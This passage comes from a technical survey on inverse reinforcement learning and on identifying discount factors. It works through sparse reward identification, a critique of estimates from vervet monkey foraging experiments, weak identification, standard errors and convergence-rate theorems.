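Later work uses a different kind of sparsity to select among rewards that fit the same behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study action-level softmax agents whose rewards can change during an episode. Their sparse solutions change the reward at as few dates as possible, but may give every state a nonzero reward. They assume γ is known.

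Their algorithm starts at the end of the episode and finds the longest final interval over which a constant reward can explain the agent's choices. It starts a new interval at the date where this fails, and repeats the process back to the beginning. They prove that no other solution has fewer reward changes. Each interval reaches back as far as possible, so no other solution can reach further back with the same number of intervals.

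With a finite sample, the analyst must estimate the policy from the observed frequencies of actions. Small errors in these frequencies could make a constant reward seem impossible, so Shehab and colleagues require the reward to fit only within error bounds. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with 50-step episodes in which the reward changed five times. The algorithm found the correct dates every time with the exact policy and with eight million paths, but it found an average of only 3.5 changes with one million paths and 1.1 with 200,000. Smaller samples have wider error bounds, which a reward with fewer changes can satisfy. The method needs so many paths partly because it estimates a separate set of choice probabilities for every cell at every date.

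Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that are sums of a few unknown features, such as being at home or near water, with weights that vary over time. Because there are few features, the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each date has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute.

They learned a reward in this way from an exact policy and used it to predict behaviour in a grid with some passages blocked. The reward transferred well to this new grid. The log-likelihood of new paths was −1.252 under the learned reward, −1.250 under the true reward and −1.324 under a reward from the standard maximum entropy method, which assumes that rewards don't change.

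Both methods select one reward from those that fit the agent's choices, so their accuracy depends on whether the assumption about the agent is true. The proof guarantees that the algorithm finds a reward with the fewest changes, but the agent's real rewards may have changed more often. If a constant reward also explains the agent's choices, the algorithm will return it.

Shehab and colleagues do not try to estimate γ, but a preference for rewards that change few times could help estimate it when the analyst also knows some of the rewards. For the child who can take the small treat halfway through the wait, this preference would favour γ = 0.9 over γ = 0.5, because only γ = 0.5 requires the reward for waiting to change. That change is small, however, and might not be detected if the error bounds are wide.

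## Joint estimation on foraging monkeys

Giwa and Lee simulated their data, so they could compare their estimates with the true rewards and discount factors. Zheng applied a corrected version of their estimator to the choices of wild monkeys, whose true discount factor γ is unknown. We can therefore judge Zheng's estimates only by how well the fitted model predicts new trials and whether the monkeys' choices could have determined γ at all.

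### Five platforms and half a banana

The data come from vervet monkeys at Lake Nabugabo in Uganda. In *Think Fast!*, Arseneau-Robar, Anderson and colleagues (2022) arranged five platforms in a pentagon with 5-metre sides. They put three kernels of corn on each of four platforms and half a banana on the fifth, inside a box with a small hole. Getting the banana out took 6.7 seconds on average, but sometimes over a minute. The monkeys came and went freely, so some foraged alone and others had rivals.

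Zheng kept 753 of the 782 solo trials and dropped the incomplete ones. A state consists of the monkey's location and the set of platforms that still have food, which gives 80 states. An action is a move to any platform or a decision to stay. The reward for a move is

r = w₁ × food − w₂ × distance,

where food is 1 for the banana, 0.05 for corn and 0 for an empty platform. Distance is 5 metres to a neighbouring platform and 8.09 metres across the pentagon. Staying carries a fixed penalty.

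The 20-to-1 ratio between banana and corn is an assumption. Zheng attributes it to the field team's preference tests, in which all five monkeys tested chose the banana. Those tests show that the monkeys preferred banana to corn, but not by how much.

The model starts once the monkey is on its first platform, because the records contain too little information to model how it chose that platform. Symmetry leaves three possible starting positions relative to the banana.

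### Estimates for monkeys foraging alone

Zheng fitted the three groups separately and together, using 80% of the trials for training. The log-likelihoods below are averages per test trial.

| Starting platform | Trials | w₁ | w₂ | γ | Test log-likelihood, separate fit | Test log-likelihood, joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the banana | 183 | 10.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −2.52 | −2.67 |
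| Two away from the banana | 458 | 10.67 | 0.69 | 0.98 | −2.57 | −2.62 |
| The banana platform | 112 | 10.66 | 0.79 | 0.99 | −3.43 | −3.45 |
| All three together | 753 | 10.61 | 0.65 | 0.986 | | |

If a monkey chose at random among the platforms that still have food, each of the 24 complete routes would be equally likely, giving a log-likelihood of −3.18. The fitted model has a higher log-likelihood than this for the first two groups, but not for monkeys that start on the banana platform. The comparison slightly favors the random rule, because returns to empty platforms are excluded from it in advance, while Zheng's model has to predict that monkeys won't make them.

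Zheng concludes that solo monkeys are very farsighted and care only about the banana. With the first group's weights, moving to a neighbouring platform for corn has a reward of 0.53 − 4.44 = −3.91. Under these weights, the monkeys visit the corn platforms only because the model doesn't include an option to leave. Zheng acknowledges that the missing option may be responsible.

The data don't support the conclusion about corn. In every complete trial the monkey makes four moves and collects food on each, so adding 5 to the reward for every such move raises the totals of all 24 complete routes equally. It also raises the value of corn next door to 1.09. The fit improves because the model now gives a lower probability to returning to an empty platform, which never happened. Zheng's formula doesn't allow this change because it fixes corn at a twentieth of the banana's value and makes the penalty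 for travel proportional to distance. Dropping incomplete trials also removed the cases where a monkey may have decided that the corn wasn't worth the trip.

The estimates of w₁ may also be unreliable, because the search started with w₁ between 10 and 11 and every estimate stayed in that range. The training log-likelihood levelled off early, but not always at its maximum. For monkeys starting next to the banana, random guessing found a better fit than gradient ascent within ten iterations, and its best guess had γ = 0.969 instead of 0.99.

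### Profiling the likelihood over γ

The likelihood profile records the best log-likelihood at each fixed γ, with the reward weights refitted every time:

ℓ_p(γ) = max over θ of ℓ(θ, γ).

If the profile is flat, the data can't distinguish between values of γ. If it has two equally high peaks, two values of γ fit the data equally well, as γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 do for the child observed at two delays. If the profile keeps rising to the edge of the permitted range, the data provide at most a lower bound on γ. If it has a single peak inside the range and the sample is large, the values of γ at which the profile is within 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

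All of this assumes that the model is correct. If an analyst fits a path-level softmax to an agent that follows an action-level softmax, the likelihood can peak sharply at the wrong parameter values.

Zheng plots the log-likelihood at 50 values of γ from 0.01 to 0.99, but holds the weights at their estimates instead of refitting them for each γ. The plot is therefore a slice through the likelihood rather than a profile, and it can have a clear peak even if γ is not identifiable. In the waiting example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.6 worsens the fit if the larger treat's value stays at 2, but refitting that value fully restores the original fit.

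For monkeys that start next to the banana, the slice rises with γ until it peaks at about γ = 0.98. The slice for monkeys that start two platforms away is similar. For monkeys that start on the banana platform, the slice rises up to γ = 0.99, the highest value allowed, so it has no peak inside the range even with the weights fixed.

### How much the routes reveal about patience

The shortest route goes around the edge of the pentagon. A monkey that starts next to the banana can get it on its first move by going one way, or on its fourth by going the other. Both routes are 20 metres long, so the direction changes the delay but not the distance travelled, which is close to an ideal exclusion restriction.

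Let D be the difference in value between banana and corn. Under path-level softmax, the log-odds of going the banana's way are D(1 − γ³). For a monkey that starts two platforms away, the two directions lead to the banana on the second or third move, and the log-odds are Dγ(1 − γ). D cancels from the ratio of the two, which is

γ/(1 + γ + γ²).

The ratio determines γ in principle, but it hardly changes when γ is high. It is 0.333 at γ = 0.99 and 0.328 at γ = 0.8.

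| | Goes the banana's way, starting next to it | Goes the shorter way to the banana, starting two away |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, D = 10.1 | 57.4% | 52.5% |
| γ = 0.8, D = 0.615 | 57.4% | 52.5% |

These are shares of the monkeys that follow the edge. Telling the two rows apart by these choices would take millions of trials. The monkeys only slightly prefer getting the banana early, which could mean that they are patient and love bananas, or that they are less patient and mildly prefer bananas to corn.

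This also explains why the slices fall so steeply at lower γ. With D held at 10.1, a γ of 0.8 would mean that 99.3% of the monkeys that start next to the banana and follow the edge go toward the banana. Refitting D removes this misfit entirely. But w₁ barely moved from its starting range, so D stayed near 10, and only a γ close to 1 could match how often the monkeys went the other way.

A true profile might still peak near 1, because routes that cut across the pentagon contain more information. Crossing adds 3.09 metres, which carries a penalty of 3.09w₂γ^t at date t. With γ = 0.8, the penalty for a crossing on the last move is about half that on the first, so the model predicts more crossings late in the trial. A high γ would then mean that monkeys avoid crossings about equally throughout, which is evidence about how noise changes during the trial, not about willingness to wait for a banana.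 Monkeys that start on the banana platform have only corn left to collect, so all their complete routes give the same food on the same dates. Their estimated γ of 0.99 therefore can't come from choosing between food now and better food later.

### Distance as a cost and as a delay

In Zheng's model, every move takes one period whether the monkey walks 5 metres or 8, and taking the banana out of the box takes no time. Distance therefore only lowers the reward. For a real monkey, a longer walk also delays the food, so the estimate of w₂ may partly reflect impatience.

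Converting metres to seconds would not fully solve this. In *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task*, toutouwai chose between nearby food and better food further away. Seven of the 20 birds took the worse food when the better food was only 10 centimetres further, a difference of about 0.1 seconds. A delay that short seems unlikely to explain the choice, so distance probably lowers the value of food in other ways too.

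Another problem is that the monkeys chose their starting positions. Arseneau-Robar and colleagues describe one strategy as stopping at one corn platform on the way to the banana. Monkeys that start next to the banana may therefore be the ones that want it most, so comparing the groups could mix differences in delay with differences in preference.

The omitted first choice may be more informative. The field team tried to keep the banana off the monkey's nearest platform, so the monkey usually chose between close corn and a more distant banana. Zheng considers adding this choice with all platforms equally far away, which poorly describes an experiment designed to make the distances unequal. With equal distances, the best route starts with the banana for any γ below 1, but only 15% of monkeys started there.

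### Building a rival into the environment

Zheng also studied trials with two monkeys, one dominant over the other. Only 126 of 299 trials remained after processing. Each of these trials appears once from the dominant monkey's side and once from the subordinate's, so the two sets of estimates come from the same trials.

The state now includes the rival's location, which brings the number of states to 240. If both monkeys arrive at the same platform, the dominant monkey gets the food. Staying has a reward of zero. The rival's behaviour is part of the transition probabilities, so the modelled monkey treats its rival as a random part of the environment.

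Zheng models the rival's behaviour in two ways. The first is an empirical model, for which Zheng counts how often rivals of each rank moved between platforms. For example, dominant monkeys on a platform next to the banana moved to the banana half the time, compared with about 4% for subordinates. The second is level-k reasoning, which starts with a level-0 rival that heads for an available platform or stays put 90% of the time. A level-1 monkey responds to a level-0 rival, and a level-2 monkey responds to a level-1 rival.

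| Model | w₁ | w₂ | γ | Test log-likelihood | Peak of the slice over γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, empirical | 10.24 | 0.31 | 0.817 | −7.18 | inside the range |
| Dominant, level 1 | 10.24 | 0.34 | 0.855 | −6.88 | inside the range |
| Dominant, level 2 | 10.24 | 0.34 | 0.99 | −7.34 | 0.99, the upper limit |
| Subordinate, empirical | 10.10 | 0.69 | 0.575 | −7.19 | 0.01, the lower limit |
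| Subordinate, level 1 | 10.10 | 0.69 | 0.576 | −8.00 | 0.01, the lower limit |
| Subordinate, level 2 | 10.10 | 0.65 | 0.654 | −6.39 | about 0.65 |

Zheng uses the test log-likelihoods to select the level-1 model for dominants and the level-2 model for subordinates, and suggests that subordinates are more myopic but reason more deeply about their rivals. Subordinates have the lower γ in all three pairs of models. But two of their three estimates are far from the peak of their slice, and the training log-likelihood of the subordinate models rose steadily over the 30 iterations, so the values near 0.575 are probably where the search stopped.

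The food weights had not converged either. At a maximum of the likelihood, the model should collect about as much food as the monkeys did. On the test trials, the fitted models collected between 0.69 and 0.88 more than the monkeys, on a scale where the banana is 1. Lowering w₁ would have reduced this gap, but with a step size of 0.02, w₁ could move by less than 0.7 in 30 iterations. Zheng finds it reassuring that the weights are similar for both ranks, but the starting range and small steps made similar values of w₁ almost certain.

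The predictions for subordinates are also inconsistent. In one state that Zheng examines, the fitted level-2 subordinate heads for the banana only 1% of the time, yet the same model predicts that subordinates get far more food than they really did. This is probably because Zheng fits a path-level model, which treats chance as something the agent can influence, but computes the policy with action-level softmax. Suppose a subordinate next to the banana has one move left, w₁ = 10.1 and w₂ = 0.65, and the dominant will take the banana with probability 0.95. Under action-level softmax, the subordinate tries for the banana 6% of the time and otherwise stays, while under the path-level model it tries 98% of the time and almost always succeeds, as though it could keep the dominant away.

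### Impatience or fear

A model that overestimates the number of bananas can fit subordinates better with a lower value for the banana or with heavier discounting. Because w₁ was almost fixed, much of the adjustment had to come from γ. Some of it also came from the distance weight, which is about twice as high for subordinates. Zheng calls the weights of the two ranks quite similar, but the gap in distance weight is a difference in reward rather than patience.

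Risk can also look like impatience. If a subordinate with γ = 0.99 expects to lose a third of its remaining food to the dominant in each period, it weights food one period away by 0.99 × 0.67 = 0.66. Zheng's transition probabilities include the chance that a rival gets to a platform first, but not threats and attacks, which Zheng removed from the records. Field observations suggest that subordinates often stop after a few platforms to avoid aggression. In the model, this counts as a choice to stay put. A monkey still working on the banana box also counts as choosing to stay, sometimes several times in a row.

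Arseneau-Robar and colleagues explain the monkeys' behaviour by risk, which does not require a change in their patience. Low-ranking monkeys rushed for the banana when a dominant was likely to displace them, and took the shorter route when dominants were far away or when they themselves were quick at opening the box.

Even a well-identified γ might not apply in other situations. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys a foraging task and a standard choice task with smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards. The monkeys were more patient when foraging, and day-to-day changes in patience on one task did not correlate with changes on the other.

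### Redesigning the experiment

Zheng proposes recording the time of every action, tracking movements precisely, and using more platforms, several bananas or a third food. To study competition, experimenters could choose which monkeys to pair. Zheng also suggests adding options for leaving or for trying unsuccessfully to get food, and applying the model to an existing experiment in which cameras recorded Japanese macaques foraging for peanuts on six platforms.

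Recorded times would let an analyst distinguish a long walk from a long wait, and an option to leave would show whether corn is worth collecting. More platforms would spread out the times at which a monkey could get the banana, making it easier to distinguish a low γ from a weak preference for bananas. None of these changes varies the delay alone, but an experimenter could do so with a box that releases the banana after a randomly chosen wait, signalled in advance, while the distances and the food stay the same. It would be best to start with solo trials, because with a rival nearby, a longer wait also increases the risk of losing the banana.

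## How fast the estimates converge, and to what

A banana box that opens after a randomly chosen wait could make a monkey's discount factor γ identifiable. If γ is identifiable, a good estimate will approach its true value as the number of observed choices grows, but getting close can take far more choices than anyone could record.

### The standard error of γ, step by step

The child with γ = 0.9, R = 2 and r = 1 commits to its choice and faces delays of one, two and three periods 1,000 times each. The analyst estimates the log-odds of waiting at each delay from the share of trials in which the child waits. If the child waits with probability p in each of n trials, that share has variance p(1−p)/n. The derivative of log(p/(1−p)) is 1/(p(1−p)), so a small error in the share becomes an error about 1/(p(1−p)) times as large in the log-odds. Multiplying the variance of the share by the square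 of this factor gives a variance of approximately 1/(n p(1−p)) for the estimated log-odds.

When neither payoff is known, γ is the ratio of the two successive drops in log-odds:

γ = (ℓ₂ − ℓ₃)/(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) = 0.162/0.18.

The delta method replaces this formula with its linear approximation near the true values. The three estimates are independent, so the variance of the estimate of γ is approximately the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of the formula's derivative with respect to that estimate. The derivatives are −γ/0.18, (1 + γ)/0.18 and −1/0.18.

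| Delay | Waits | Log-odds | Variance of log-odds | Derivative of γ | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 0.800 | 0.00467 | −5.00 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 65.0% | 0.620 | 0.00440 | 10.56 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 61.3% | 0.458 | 0.00421 | −5.56 | 0.130 |

The contributions add up to 0.737, so the standard error is √0.737 ≈ 0.86. Since γ must lie between 0 and 1, the analyst has learned almost nothing about it from 3,000 choices.

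If the analyst knows that r = 1, two delays are enough to estimate γ, because γ = (ℓ₂ + 1)/(ℓ₁ + 1) = 1.62/1.8. The derivatives of γ with respect to ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are −0.5 and 0.556, so the variance of the estimate is 0.25 × 0.00467 + 0.309 × 0.00440 = 0.00253 and the standard error is 0.050. Without knowing r, the analyst would need about 290 times as many choices at each delay to get the same standard error.

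Without r, the only sign that γ is 0.9 rather than 1 is that the second drop is smaller than the first. The difference between the drops is 0.018, with a standard error of 0.16. When r is known, the analyst instead compares 1.62 with 1.8, which are both large relative to their errors.

Spreading out the delays helps about as much as knowing a payoff.

| Known payoffs | Delays | Standard error of γ |
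|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 0.86 |
| None | 1, 8, 15 | 0.034 |
| r | 1, 2 | 0.050 |
| r | 1, 2, 3 | 0.026 |
| r and R | 1 | 0.034 |

With delays of 1, 8 and 15 periods, the ratio of the drops is γ⁷ = 0.478, which is easy to tell apart from 1. But these longer delays require a stronger exclusion restriction, since boredom has more time to build up over 15 periods than over three.

### Weak identification

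Econometricians call a parameter weakly identified when it is identifiable but has little effect on the data. The matrix J is then invertible but nearly singular. A child with γ = 0.8, R = 1.2 and r = 0.16 waits 69.0%, 64.7% and 61.2% of the time at the three short delays. A child with γ = 0.97, R = 6 and r = 5.02 waits 69.0%, 65.1% and 61.2% of the time. Both children's rates are within 0.3 percentage points of the original child's at every delay, while the sampling error in each rate is about 1.5 points.

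The delta method is unreliable here. It assumes that the errors are small compared with the quantities in the formula, but the first drop is 0.18 and has a standard error of 0.095. In about half of all samples of this size, the ratio of the drops falls outside 0 to 1. Even if the sample matched the true waiting rates exactly, a likelihood ratio test at the 5% level would not reject any γ strictly between 0 and 1. A likelihood profile would show this, so it is worth reporting along with the standard error.

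The standard error is 27/√n with three short delays and 1.6/√n with two delays and r known. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a theorem that gives only the rate can't be used to tell a very poor design from a good one.

### What the estimates approach in large samples

If γ is not identifiable, the starting point or a penalty determines where the estimates end up on a curve such as γR = 1.8. If the likelihood isn't concave, the search can fail to reach the maximum. Restarting the search from different points helps to tell these problems apart. Runs that end at different values of γ with equal likelihoods suggest that γ is not identifiable, while unequal likelihoods show that some runs missed the maximum.

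Under misspecification, the search can work perfectly and the estimate can still miss. It tends to the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no choice with true probability p and model probability q, this divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only if q = p. The expected log-likelihood is a constant minus the divergence, so maximising one minimises the other.

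In the earlier example, the child discounts hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + t), and values the treats at 1 and 4. The child waits 73.1% of the time when the delay is one period and 58.3% when it is two. An analyst who knows the payoffs but assumes exponential discounting would infer γ = 0.5 from only the first delay and γ = 0.577 from only the second. With equal numbers of choices at both delays, the estimate tends to 0.548, which predicts waiting rates of 76.7% and 55.0%.

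The standard error around 0.548 is 0.012 with 1,000 choices at each delay and 0.0004 with a million. It measures how precisely the analyst has located the best-fitting γ, although no single γ describes the child. Recording a larger share of trials at the longer delay moves the limit towards 0.577. If the model were correct, the mix of trials would affect only the precision of the estimate.

When the model is misspecified, the covariance of the estimates is H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n instead of J⁻¹/n, where H is the curvature of the expected loss and G is the covariance of its gradient for one observation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states this classical result as the starting point for its bounds.

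If the payoffs are known, 1,000 choices at each delay would usually be enough to reject the fitted rates. An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs and observes three delays can't detect the misfit, because γ = 0.5, R = 2.67 and r = 0.33 reproduce this child's behaviour at all three delays exactly.

### Rewards recovered by least squares

In the waiting example, the analyst estimates only two or three numbers. In an environment with many states, the analyst must also learn the policy in every state. Recent statistical theory for softmax agents covers this harder problem, but only when γ is known or there is no discounting.

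Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study one long recording of N choices by an action-level softmax agent with known γ and λ. They first estimate the policy by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty for complexity. They then shape the log-policy reward, λ log π̂(a|s), to minimise its mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the agent visits it. They call the unique minimiser canonical and present it as a representative of the compatible rewards, without claiming that it is the true one.

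Canonical rewards can give very inaccurate predictions when the environment changes. Suppose every treat returns the child to the start, so that it chooses repeatedly. With rewards of 1 for the small treat, 0 for waiting and 2 for the larger treat, the child now waits only 37.3% of the time, because waiting uses up a period in which it could have had another small treat. The canonical rewards, which are 0.029, −0.025 and −0.023 respectively, reproduce this percentage exactly. But if both treats became available immediately, the child would pick the larger one 73.1% of the time, while the canonical rewards would predict 48.7%. With more data, the estimates would converge to these misleading rewards.

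Belomestny and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the canonical reward falls as D/N, apart from logarithmic factors, where D measures the complexity of the analyst's class of policies, much like a number of parameters. This rate holds if the class contains the true policy, every policy in the class gives every action at least some fixed minimum probability, and the analyst adds no penalty. The proof relies on the shaping step being an orthogonal projection, which can't make an error larger, so recovering this reward is almost no harder than learning the logarithm of the policy.

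Convergence is slower when the analyst assumes only that action values vary smoothly with the state. For d state variables and smoothness b (roughly, the number of derivatives), the squared error falls as N^(−2b/(2b+d)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. With b = 2, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data with two state variables and about 3,200 times as much with ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a minimax lower bound, which limits how well any estimator can do in the worst case. The bound has the same exponent even though it concerns rewards for which the analyst already knows the shaping function, so the difficulty lies in learning the policy.

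These bounds apply when the projection is exact, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. If the analyst has to approximate these probabilities, the bound on the additional error contains a factor of 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99.

### Faster rates for linear rewards

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers n independent recordings of fixed length and a reward that is linear in d known features with identifiable weights. The model has no γ because the agent adds up rewards and entropy bonuses without discounting. An analyst could multiply the features at date t by a known γ^t, but the entropy bonus would stay undiscounted, so the modelled agent's choices would get noisier over time, as in path-level softmax.

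Its main theorem is about min-max inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for weights under which the fitted policy collects the same average features as the agent. With unlimited data, this method is equivalent to maximum likelihood. With finite data, the equivalence holds in general only if transitions are deterministic, because random transitions make the observed features vary by chance.

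Suppose an agent can either take nothing or toss a fair coin that pays 2 or nothing, and it values each unit of money at θ = 1. The log-odds of tossing are 1, so it tosses 73.1% of the time. Maximum likelihood uses only how often the agent tosses, and the variance of its estimate over n trials is 1/(0.197n) = 5.1/n. The min-max method matches average winnings, which also depend on how the coins landed. Winnings have a variance of 0.928 per trial and their mean rises by 0.197 per unit of θ, so the variance of this estimate is 0.928/(0.197²n), or about 24/n. The min-max method needs 4.7 times as much data for the same variance.

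But its loss is convex, whereas random transitions can make the likelihood non-concave even when there is no γ to estimate. It remains open whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute when transitions are random.

The theorem shows that the squared error of the min-max method's weights falls as 1/n once n is large enough, so the weights approach their limit at a rate of 1/√n. The divergence between the agent's paths and the fitted ones also falls as 1/n, towards zero if the model is correct and otherwise towards a level determined by the smallest divergence the model can achieve. Earlier bounds on the excess loss fell only as 1/√n. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no estimator can achieve a squared error of smaller order than d/n.

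The theorem weights errors by the curvature H, so an error in a nearly flat direction, where identification is weak, hardly counts. In the child example, the expected squared error of the three maximum likelihood estimates, weighted by J, is about 3/n for any delays that identify them, even though the standard error of γ is 0.86 with one set of delays and 0.034 with another. Flat directions also affect the sample size the theorem requires, which grows as the smallest curvature shrinks.

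*Fast Rates* also gives a bound for maximum likelihood that allows random transitions and applies at every sample size. If the model is correct, the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the difference between two distributions) between the distribution of the agent's paths and the fitted one falls as d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound limits the error in the fitted behaviour but not in the weights, and it assumes that the search has found the global maximum.

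### Confidence intervals for a given γ

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* takes γ as known and estimates single quantities that depend on rewards, such as the difference in value between two policies, instead of the whole reward function. When the log-policy reward is not enough, the analyst must fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

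The policy can be estimated with a flexible machine learning method, whose slow convergence would normally bias the result. The proposed estimator adds a correction that cancels the first-order effect of errors in the policy and the transitions, leaving only products and squares of those errors. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), these terms shrink faster than n^(−1/2) and become negligible next to sampling noise. The final estimate is then approximately normal with a standard error proportional to 1/√n, and no regular estimator has a smaller limiting variance under the same assumptions. These include independent recordings and a positive lower bound on every action's probability in every state.

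In simulations that estimated a fixed policy's value, the uncorrected estimate had a bias of 0.046 with 2,500 recordings and 0.082 with 10,000. The correction reduced the bias to 0.036 and 0.014, respectively. Across this task and a second one, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90% to 97% of the time.

One application uses Donna Gilleskie's 1998 model, in which employed people who fall ill decide each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The data cover 731 illnesses. The table shows two results for three assumed values of the daily discount factor γ, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals do not include uncertainty about γ. The rewards are relative to working without seeing a doctor.

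| Assumed γ | Change in doctor visits if people can't make them in the first three days | Reward on the first day for staying home without seeing a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.225 [−0.251, −0.198] | 0.18 [−0.08, 0.43] |
| 0.95 | −0.225 [−0.253, −0.197] | 0.46 [0.15, 0.77] |
| 0.99 | −0.232 [−0.263, −0.200] | 0.86 [0.35, 1.37] |

The predicted effect on visits hardly depends on γ, but the estimated reward rises almost fivefold. The reward estimates at γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.99 each lie outside the other's interval. A reader who saw only one row could not know this.

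The same application finds that the restriction raises the value of the patients' policy by about 0.4. This doesn't mean that patients would be better off, because the policy value here counts only rewards and leaves out the entropy bonus, or equivalently the shocks that made some patients want a visit. When the bonus is included, an additional option always adds value for a softmax agent.

### Rarely visited states

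The variance 1/(n p(1 − p)) applies to each state separately, where n is the number of choices recorded in that state. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the number of recordings needed to see each of the S states the expert visits at least once. Let q be the probability that one recording includes the rarest of these states. N independent recordings all miss a given state with probability at most (1 − q)^N, so they miss at least one of the S states with probability at most S(1 − q)^N. This is below δ if N is at least log(S/δ)/q.

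Zheng's model of solo monkeys has 80 states. If the rarest appears in one recording in 1,000, about 7,400 recordings are enough to see every state at least once with 95% probability. Collecting 1,000 choices in the rarest state would take about a million recordings.

Rare actions cause the same difficulty, even in common states. Harold Zurcher would replace a new engine only about once in 17,000 months, so estimating the log-odds of that decision with a standard error of 0.1 would take 1.7 million monthly decisions about new engines.

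Poor estimates in one state also spread to others. With the reference action's reward fixed at zero, V = (I − γP₀)⁻¹m, where m is the negative log-probability of the reference action in each state. An error in m at a rare state therefore affects the value of every state from which repeating that action can lead there. In the worst case, errors in m grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at Rust's 0.9999. Estimating γ from an exclusion restriction relies on the same values, so rare states can make the estimate imprecise even if the two states being compared are common.

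A single long recording is also less informative if the agent moves slowly between parts of the environment. Belomestny and colleagues' bounds depend on the number of choices, N, divided by the mixing time, which is roughly the number of periods the agent takes to forget where it started. With a mixing time of 50, 10,000 choices count for about as much as 200 would with a mixing time of one.

The error measure can hide poor coverage because it weights each state by how often the agent visits it. A state that accounts for 0.1% of visits adds little to the error, even if its estimated reward is far off. If a new environment raises that share to 20%, the same mistake adds 200 times as much.

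The theorem for linear rewards doesn't require the agent to visit every state, because the same weights apply everywhere and the analyst can learn them from states the agent visits often. The estimated rewards in rarely visited states are then extrapolations, and the recordings contain little evidence for checking them.
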